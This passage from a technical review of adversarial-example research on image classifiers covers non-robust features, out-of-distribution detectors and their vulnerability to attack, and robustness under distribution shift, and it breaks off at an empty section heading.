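Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't seem to use shared features. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class, and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same design. The altered image has to fool f while the other networks still get it right. The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

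| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Normal test accuracy after training on next-class examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned nothing useful about real photographs. This also counts against distillation as a full explanation of the original result, since the labels on these examples match the first network's outputs just as well as the original labels did.

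Nakkiran then showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data seem to contain no non-robust features. Each of his images was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Colour values ran from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier could withstand any change of up to 0.9 in each value. He also trained a neural network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by at most 0.01 was enough to change this network's answer on almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier became vulnerable in a similar way when they forced it to fit every image.

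Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. Their claim had been only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs would not remove those.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often standard attacks find each kind. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and averaged their predictions. Their score for an adversarial example is

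JS(prediction for the original, prediction for the altered image) / ρ,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities, and ρ is its average value for pairs of ordinary images from the original and target classes. A score near 1 means that the change affected the four networks about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that it mattered only to the attacked network, so Crawford and colleagues call the example an adversarial bug.

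The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with scores below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method for finding weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
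| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on ordinary networks mostly found bugs, while stronger ones almost always changed features that the other networks also used. SAM reduced the share of bugs but did not make the features harder to change. The average change needed was 0.013 per colour value for both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. So a method that reduces one of these weaknesses may not reduce the other.

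The shares depend on the attack and don't show how many bugs exist. At 8/255, only 0.2% of the PGD examples for ordinary networks were bugs, yet Nakkiran's attack produced one for nearly every image at the same budget. The score also relies on the assumption that networks with the same design don't share flaws unrelated to the data. In support of the score, Crawford and colleagues repeated the next-class experiment and found that accuracy fell from 33.4% to 7.8% when they used examples that didn't transfer. Flipping, cropping or slightly recolouring such examples restored the correct label 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD examples.

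### How useful are these features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They built training images that contained only the features of an ordinary classifier, then trained networks on them with several methods. For each method, they divided the accuracy reached with these images by the accuracy reached with the original photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, this ratio was 0.645 when the network learned from labels. It was 0.074 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image without using labels. Robust features had a ratio of at least 0.67 with every method.

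Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. But they extracted the features from a classifier trained on labels, and networks trained in other ways may have their own non-robust features. Their results limit how general the patterns are but don't contradict the 43.7% result, which only requires that the patterns predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to overlapping features inside the network.

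Non-robust features are also hard to remove from a dataset. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on images built from a robust network's features. Under an L∞ attack at 8/255, the new network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks of this size changed shared features and did not rely on bugs, so the new network had apparently learned non-robust features again.

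Models are trained to predict labels, so by that standard it isn't a mistake to use a faint pattern that really predicts them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial vulnerability as a human phenomenon, since people decide which changes to an image shouldn't matter. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that these patterns are not just a product of overfitting and suggests that people may miss them because human perception is limited. Relying on them may still be a flaw, depending on what happens when the data change.

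### Do fragile patterns also fail under distribution shift?

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in their comment on the paper that non-robust features are a special case of a known problem. Models rely on superficial correlations in their training data that may not hold when the data change. They saw an adversarial attack as a distribution shift chosen to do the most damage, and they urged researchers to study many kinds of shift instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

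In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a much broader set of changes. But they pointed out that most people had treated both adversarial examples and errors on noisy images as bugs that better models would not have. If useful features cause the errors on noisy images, a model that is better at predicting labels may rely on those features just as much. Ilyas and colleagues had made the related point that Ford and colleagues' account does not explain the errors in noise.

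The two positions are compatible because a feature's usefulness is defined as an average over one particular distribution of images. A pattern can correlate strongly with the labels in that distribution but have no correlation, or the opposite correlation, in images from another source. Non-robust features can therefore be real patterns in the training data and also cause failures on other data.

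Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested this on five collections of small medical images. They compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks trained only on adversarial examples with random target labels. They then added noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions to the test images. For two of the collections, the table shows balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes.

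| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in all five collections, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but raised accuracy on corrupted images in four of them, by 8 to 33 points. Networks trained only on adversarial examples reached 59.2% accuracy on unaltered tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. On most of the corrupted collections, however, they did only slightly better than chance. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, on which non-robust features held up well under corruption. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore still survive blur or noise.

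These results are the most direct evidence that non-robust features connect the two failures, but they don't isolate the features' effect. Adversarial training changes more than which patterns a network uses, and Goh's concern about traces of robust features applies to the random-target images. The corruptions were also all artificial, so images from another hospital would be a better test of natural distribution shift.

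Fragile patterns may also cause errors on ordinary images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%. Removing fine detail from the images in that 4.3% corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's errors on them. But the ordinary network had got all of those images wrong, so almost any alteration could only raise its accuracy on them.

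Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail from these images into others. The network gave the new image the original wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the detail seems to cause the error only in combination with the rest of its own image. At least in these errors, a non-robust feature isn't a standalone pattern like the faint colour difference between cats and dogs in the calculation above.

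### Changes that should matter but don't

A network that relies on a few predictive patterns may ignore everything else that distinguishes the classes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called this excessive invariance. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change to the input changes the correct answer but not the network's answer.

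To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. A small part of the list, z_s, contains the class scores, and the rest, z_n, doesn't affect the classification. They combined z_s from one ImageNet photograph with z_n from another and ran the classifier backwards. Each resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first photograph.

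The classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, similar to that of some standard networks of the time. A gradient-based search found the same weakness in a standard network, although the scores matched only approximately. Any network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores. Surprisingly, these images include recognisable pictures of the wrong objects.

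Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards a network for using enough information to predict the training labels, but not for using all the relevant information. If fur texture is enough to identify cats, the network can ignore ears and whiskers. They proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This should move all the information about the class into the scores. They proved that the scores would then keep this information under certain distribution shifts, if the training succeeds and the shift doesn't make z_n more informative.

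Relying on too few features could cause opposite kinds of error. If a network identifies cats mainly by a faint texture, an attacker can change its answer by altering the texture. The attacker can also replace the cat with another animal and keep the answer "cat" by preserving the texture, which is an example of excessive invariance. An object of an unseen class could also be labeled "cat" if it happens to have the texture.

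### Shortcuts as a common cause

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines shortcuts as rules that hold in the training data but fail in the real world. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) calls learning such rules a central cause of failure under distribution shift. If non-robust features are shortcuts, Ilyas and colleagues' account is a version of the common-cause reading, because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that an attacker can reverse and patterns that disappear in new data.

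But a shortcut can be robust to small perturbations. If most cats in the training photographs are lying on sofas, a network may use the sofa to identify them. Changing each colour value by 3% won't remove the sofa, so the sofa is a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but it fails when a dog is lying there instead. A faint fur texture, by contrast, might identify cats in any home and fail only when an attacker or heavy blur disrupts it.

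Removing non-robust features could therefore make a network rely more on the sofa. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training can reduce robustness to distribution shift. That finding is less surprising if the two failures come from different patterns that the same training objective rewards than if they always come from the same patterns.

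Methods that target shortcuts directly can involve a trade-off like the one in medical images. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) added artificial shortcuts to training images and tested ways of steering networks towards the relevant parts of each image. Networks that relied less on the shortcut could lose accuracy on test images where it still predicted the correct label, and gain accuracy where it didn't.

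Reliance on shortcuts is therefore a plausible cause of both adversarial errors and wrong labels on corrupted or shifted images. It can't explain Nakkiran's bugs, which exploit no pattern that helps with real photographs. It also only partly explains high confidence on unseen classes, such as fish, because even a network that used no shortcuts would have no label for them.

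## Do adversarial inputs look unfamiliar to the network?

Most experiments that compare how networks respond to adversarial examples and to out-of-distribution inputs find that the responses differ, sometimes in opposite directions. If both kinds of input exposed the same flaw, the responses should be similar. Networks tend to become less certain as inputs become more unfamiliar, but a standard attack can make them more certain than they are about ordinary photographs. Detectors built to catch unfamiliar inputs therefore miss most adversarial examples, although a detector trained on both kinds of input can catch many of each.

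### Why predictions drift towards a constant guess

The linear account doesn't explain why networks are often less confident about pictures from outside their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer an explanation. They compare a network's predictions with the optimal constant solution, the best single answer the network could give if it had to ignore its input:

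f\* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this answer is the share of each class in the training data, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10.

They tested networks on shifted versions of eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from patients in other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each shifted set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant guess. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

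Some of the networks predicted a number and a margin of uncertainty, and this margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the networks' outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how a layer computes its output, σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the representation from the previous layer, W the weights, b the biases and σ a non-linear function:

1. Training leaves the weights of the later layers responsive mainly to a few directions, the ones in which representations of training images vary.
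2. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so Wφ is smaller than usual. The loss builds up from layer to layer.
3. The biases, which don't depend on the input, then determine most of the output. In a trained network, the biases alone produce something close to the constant guess.

Measurements on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images supported each step. For example, when the researchers set a late layer's representation to zero, the output closely matched the constant guess. The same trends appeared in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches, and in networks with and without normalisation layers.

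They also proved a version of the result for simplified ReLU networks. When these networks are very deep and wide, each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction, and an input that misses this direction in any layer produces an output near zero. The final bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the constant guess only if these examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

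This is consistent with the theorem that ReLU networks become certain far from the data, because scaling up an input without limit eventually makes its representations larger too. A sketch of a dog, by contrast, has ordinary pixel values but lacks many of the features that later layers respond to.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the drift. The shifted images all showed objects from known classes, so the experiments didn't directly test unseen classes such as the fish. No one seems to have independently replicated the results either. *Exactness at Inference* reports the opposite on a mathematical function, where ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers far from the training data. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, which may explain the difference.

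Where the drift does occur, it can make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the constant guess for the reward of choosing any label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often, though it had not been trained on noisy images. A standard classifier, which cannot decline, kept choosing labels.

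### Adversarial digits move the other way

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. The first was a set of handwritten digits altered with FGSM. By the researchers' measure, these digits were less familiar than ordinary ones, but the network's predictions were farther from the constant guess, and its representations were larger in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the input more closely with the network's weights. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which a perturbation adds patterns the network has learned to use. But the test involved only one attack on a small network.

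The second exception came from image noise rather than an attacker. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant guess when the faces were blurred. But with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, its representations grew, its predictions moved away from the constant guess, and it estimated higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, but they didn't test this.

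So the important difference may be whether a change adds or removes patterns that the network uses, not whether someone chose it deliberately. Blur removes these patterns, while impulse noise and adversarial perturbations seem to add them. Shrinking representations can explain uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, but not confident errors on adversarial ones.

The two kinds of behaviour could still have a common source. If each layer responds strongly to only a few directions, an input with only a small component along them leads to the constant guess, and a small change along them can produce a confident error. Kang and colleagues' theorem covers only the constant guess.

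### How detectors score an input

An OOD detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images pass. Three scores are common:

- **Maximum softmax probability** is the classifier's confidence in its top class. A refinement called ODIN divides the class scores by a large constant and first alters the image slightly to raise the confidence, because familiar images usually gain more from this than unfamiliar ones.
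- **Energy** uses the raw class scores zᵢ before softmax. The familiarity score is log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and the energy is its negative. For class scores of 2, 1 and 0, the familiarity score is 2.4. Adding 10 to all three leaves the softmax confidence at 67% but raises the familiarity score to 12.4, so energy keeps information that softmax discards.
- **Mahalanobis distance** compares the activations f(x) in a hidden layer with those of the training images. The score is the maximum over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), where μ_c is the average activation for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the activations rarely vary.

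The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random familiar image higher than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a lower figure means the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

### Most detectors accept adversarial examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tested whether detectors flag adversarial examples made to fool a classifier. They made these images with PGD, which changed each colour value by at most 1/255 and did not target the detector. The table compares how often each detector flagged these images with how often it flagged images from six unrelated collections, including house numbers, textures and rooms. Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when shown unrelated images from the web.

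| Detector | CIFAR-10 network: unrelated images | CIFAR-10 network: adversarial examples | CIFAR-100 network: unrelated images | CIFAR-100 network: adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.3% | 10.8% | 18.3% | 0.1% |
| ODIN | 74.2% | 4.0% | 41.2% | 0.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.0% | 7.1% | 46.3% | 4.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 12.2% | 43.5% | 4.4% |

Every detector is set to flag 5% of ordinary test images, so a rate near 5% on adversarial examples means that they looked about as familiar as ordinary photographs. The softmax detector for CIFAR-100 flagged far less than 5% of them, so the attack had made the images look more familiar than ordinary ones, as in Kang and colleagues' test with digits. This is strong evidence against the testable version of the identity reading, at least for small perturbations.

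Whether adversarial inputs look unfamiliar to the network depends on the attack and the detector. A perturbation that only just changes the label leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low and a softmax detector may flag it. Larger perturbations may be easier to detect in the hidden layers, which would fit Borji's finding that a detector based on activations caught almost all the PGD images that a softmax detector missed.

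Chen and colleagues think that a detector should accept these images, because a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat. In their view, the mistake lies with the classifier.

### One detector for four kinds of error

Other researchers want a detector to flag any input that the classifier gets wrong. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard built one for corrupted, out-of-distribution, adversarial and ordinary misclassified images. They combined the activations in a network's last hidden layer with its sorted softmax probabilities. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between two groups, to separate all four kinds of error from correctly classified images.

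The detector's AUROC was 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 94.1% on ImageNet, compared with 92.5% and 88.1% for softmax probability alone. The gap was much wider on errors in which the network was more than 99.999% confident, where the detector reached 92.2% and softmax probability reached 51.3%, close to chance.

This does not establish a single flaw, because inputs can lie on the same side of a boundary without resembling one another. Gorbett and Blanchard also trained linear classifiers to tell the kinds of error apart. These separated FGSM images from unseen CIFAR-100 objects with an AUROC of 98.8%, and from corrupted images with 98.1%. Gorbett and Blanchard attribute their results to the geometry of a space with 2,058 features, where a flat boundary can separate many different groups.

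A better test of similarity is to leave one kind of error out of the training and see whether the detector still recognises it. The detector still recognised house numbers and corrupted images well, with AUROCs of 98.7% and 95.2%. For FGSM images, its AUROC fell from 99.9% to 82.2%. Softmax probability alone had reached 83.0% on these images, so training on the other errors apparently gave the detector no advantage on adversarial ones.

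Even the combined detector failed on PGD images. The network's average confidence in them was nearly 100%, higher than for the other kinds of error or for correctly classified ImageNet photographs (80%). A detector trained only on PGD images caught them easily. Gorbett and Blanchard concluded that PGD examples need their own detector, which weakens the case for using a single detector.

They did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. They expect that an attack on the hidden activations would probably defeat it, and they mention an existing attack that imitates the activations of other images to defeat an earlier detector.

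### Small changes can reverse a detector's verdict

A detector computes its score from the image, so an attacker can search for a small change to the image that raises or lowers the score. By contrast, the attacks in Chen and colleagues' table targeted only the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues call resistance to attacks on the detector "robust OOD detection."

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested detectors based on a Vision Transformer, a large network already trained on millions of other images. The detectors had to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but different classes. Before any attack, the best detector slightly exceeded the human benchmark of about 96%. The table shows the AUROC after an attack changed each colour value of the CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255.

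| Detector | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% |

The CLIP detector compares an image's similarity to the names of familiar classes with its similarity to the names of unfamiliar ones. It was the least robust of the four, despite being trained on images and captions. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. Combining two networks also helped, raising the relative distance's AUROC under attack to 78.6%.

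Image size had a large effect on detection. The transformer takes 384-by-384-pixel images, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images and let the attack alter the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixels. When the attack could alter only the original 32-by-32 images, the AUROC for the Mahalanobis detector was 93.1% instead of 41.3%. This agrees with Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' finding that larger versions of the same images need smaller changes per pixel. However, Fort used only one fairly simple attack on at most 128 images, so a stronger attack might lower all of these figures.

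The classifier's confidence follows the same pattern. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) found that CIFAR-10 networks classified unrelated images with an average confidence of 53%, which rose to 100% after adversarial changes to the images. Detectors that had caught about 85% of the unaltered images missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones.

Attacks on adversarially trained networks also succeeded up to four times as often when they started from unrelated images as when they started from familiar ones. This makes sense because adversarial training doesn't correct how the network responds to unrelated images, such as a picture of a fish, so an attacker can often still alter one to make the network confidently label it a cat.

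These attacks show that a detector can have the same weakness as the classifier it protects, not that adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs are alike. A network's low confidence on a fish is therefore useful for catching inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, but not for stopping an attacker.

### Robust detection up to 2026

One response is to train against attacks on the detector. Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, resembles ACET but uses web images instead of noise, and it alters the familiar images as well. It minimises

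E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)] + λ E[max over δ of L(u + δ, uniform)],

where x is a familiar image with label y, u is a web image, and "uniform" gives every class the same probability. On CIFAR-10, under attacks of 1/255 on both familiar and unrelated images, ALOE's AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary outlier exposure.

Later tests were much less favourable. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, re-tested several detectors with a budget of 8/255 and up to 1,000 attack steps. They also used a harder task, separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for five detectors. All except VOS were designed to resist attacks, and AROS is Mirzaei and Mathis's own.

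| Detector | Unaltered images | Gaussian noise | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 87.9% | 56.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 94.2% | 57.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 54.5% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 58.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 84.3% | 80.1% | 76.4% |

Ordinary noise alone brought four of the five detectors close to chance. Detectors therefore seem to be fragile to both random noise and deliberate changes, as classifiers are. But a method that improves robustness to one does not necessarily improve robustness to the other, since RODEO resisted PGD far better than VOS did but resisted noise hardly any better.

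AROS starts from an adversarially trained network. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's representations of each class and samples very unlikely points to use in place of pictures of unfamiliar objects. A further layer moves each representation z according to a learned rule, dz/dt = h(z). Training encourages familiar and unfamiliar points to settle at separate stable positions, so that the effect of a small change dies away. When Mirzaei and Mathis trained the same system without the terms that encourage stability, its AUROC under PGD fell from 80.1% to 17.6%.

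The same damping could weaken the gradients that many attacks follow, so an independent re-test like the one Croce and Hein ran on classifiers would be useful. The robustness also involves a trade-off. One detector in Mirzaei and Mathis's comparison scored 100% on unaltered images but only 1.8% under PGD.

Some methods provide guarantees instead of test results. Karunanayake and colleagues describe one called GOOD, which calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in a network can take when every pixel may change by up to ε. This gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for an unfamiliar image under any attack that stays within ε.

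By 2026, leading detectors were still highly vulnerable, according to Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their method, ROSS, works with networks that have already been trained. It adds random noise to several copies of an image, scores each copy with an existing detector, and calculates the median score m and the typical deviation from it, s. The final score is

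min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/s),

where S₉₅ is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. ROSS exceeded earlier methods under attack by up to 40 percentage points of AUROC. It also resisted attempts to move the score in either direction, whereas ODIN and another detector that alters images before scoring them were each vulnerable in one direction.

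ROSS relies on a link between unfamiliarity and sensitivity to small changes. In tests on unaltered images with a CIFAR-10 network, the variation in scores alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 70.5%, compared with 83.7% for the median score. The network's output therefore tends to be less stable on unfamiliar images, which is some evidence for a common cause.

However, Stoica and colleagues had to restrict the bonus to images with high median scores, because some very unfamiliar images get low scores that hardly vary. Kang and colleagues' mechanism would explain this, because small changes to the image make little difference once the biases determine most of the output.

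## Does repairing one weakness repair the other?

Repairing one weakness usually repairs only part of the other. Adversarial training helps image classifiers handle noise and blur, but it can make them worse at handling fog and low contrast, and it does little for most natural distribution shifts, such as unaltered photographs from a new source. Larger and more varied training sets help somewhat with such photographs but don't protect a network from adversarial attacks.

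### Separating robustness from accuracy

A network that does well on unfamiliar photographs may simply be a better classifier overall. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on a new one, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, even though its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points and the first network's fell by only 5.

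To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. These included adversarial examples, artificial corruptions and unaltered photographs from other sources. The researchers first plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary networks on the original test set against their accuracy on a new one. After a rescaling of the axes, the points lay close to a straight line, so a network's ordinary accuracy was enough to predict how it would do on the new photographs. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network beats this prediction:

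ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracy of network f on the original and new test sets, and β gives the line's prediction. If the line predicts 64% and the network scores 66%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

A treatment can raise effective robustness and still be useless, for example if it lowers accuracy on both test sets but lowers it less on the new one. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the treated network and f is the same network without the treatment. A useful treatment should have positive values for both measures.

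### Photographs from new sources

Robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that imitates the original test set, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with the loss of accuracy under PGD attack.

Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. Networks that were more accurate on images with blur or changes in brightness also tended to do better on new photographs. But training networks on blurred or brightened images gave them no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so the correlation doesn't seem to be causal.

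Adversarial training did help, by one measure, in a test on video. Neighbouring frames look almost identical to people, but a network may label a dog correctly in one frame and wrongly in the next. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst frame in a short stretch of video. The effective robustness of adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 percentage points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. However, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the training reduced accuracy more than it improved it.

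Transfer was clearest on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers that remove noise from its internal features, reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Relying less on fine texture may have helped, since paintings often lack the fine texture of photographs. Combining two data augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, also gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

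### Photographs chosen for their difficulty

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents photographs that networks misclassify. Despite the title, these are a natural distribution shift, because nobody altered the images. The team downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and filtered them with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They discarded every picture that the network classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. From the rest, they chose 7,500 clear photographs by hand and called the collection ImageNet-A. One shows a candle, which a network classifies as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin.

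They then trained a similar network, ResNeXt-50, in several ways. Stylised training replaces the textures of the training photographs with those of paintings.

| Training | Ordinary test photographs | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.22% | 1.31% |
| With random noise | 88.93% | 2.13% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 83.95% | 2.28% |
| Adversarial, with 10-step PGD | 81.88% | 2.69% |
| Stylised images only | 65.87% | 2.09% |

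PGD training doubled accuracy on ImageNet-A, but that meant classifying only about one more photograph in 70 correctly, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 7 points. Scores on ImageNet-A are very low partly because filtering removed everything that a similar network could recognise. Still, just using a larger network, ResNeXt-101, raised accuracy to 7.3%. Much of that gain may reflect better classification in general. Taori and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

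Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 2,000 pictures of unseen classes that ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a familiar class, like the fish in the running example. Robust training methods hardly helped networks detect these pictures, so the transfer reading fails here too.

### Why noise and blur differ from fog

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noise both improve performance on noise and blur but worsen it on fog and low contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this result in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, such as the contrast between a pale cat and a dark sofa, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, such as fine fur.

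Noise adds a lot of high-frequency detail compared with what photographs normally contain, and blur removes such detail. Fog and low contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore high frequencies, which helps it cope with noise and blur but makes it depend more on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" tests how sensitive networks are to different frequencies by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with noise or adversarial examples were much more robust than the ordinary network at high frequencies, but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones.

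In a second test, Yin and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. They trained one network with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from its input images, and another with a high-pass filter, which removes low ones. The table gives both networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, along with that of a network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

| Images | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
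|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 67.5% | 86.1% |

The low-pass filter reproduced the trade-off without any adversarial examples or added noise. Its average was also slightly higher than the 81.0% that an adversarially trained network reached in the same comparison. Much of adversarial training's benefit on corrupted images may therefore come from ignoring fine detail.

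High-frequency detail helps ordinary networks classify images. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images that contained only high frequencies, the networks reached about 50% accuracy, although people could hardly see anything in them. These patterns resemble Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features.

### Where the frequency account fails

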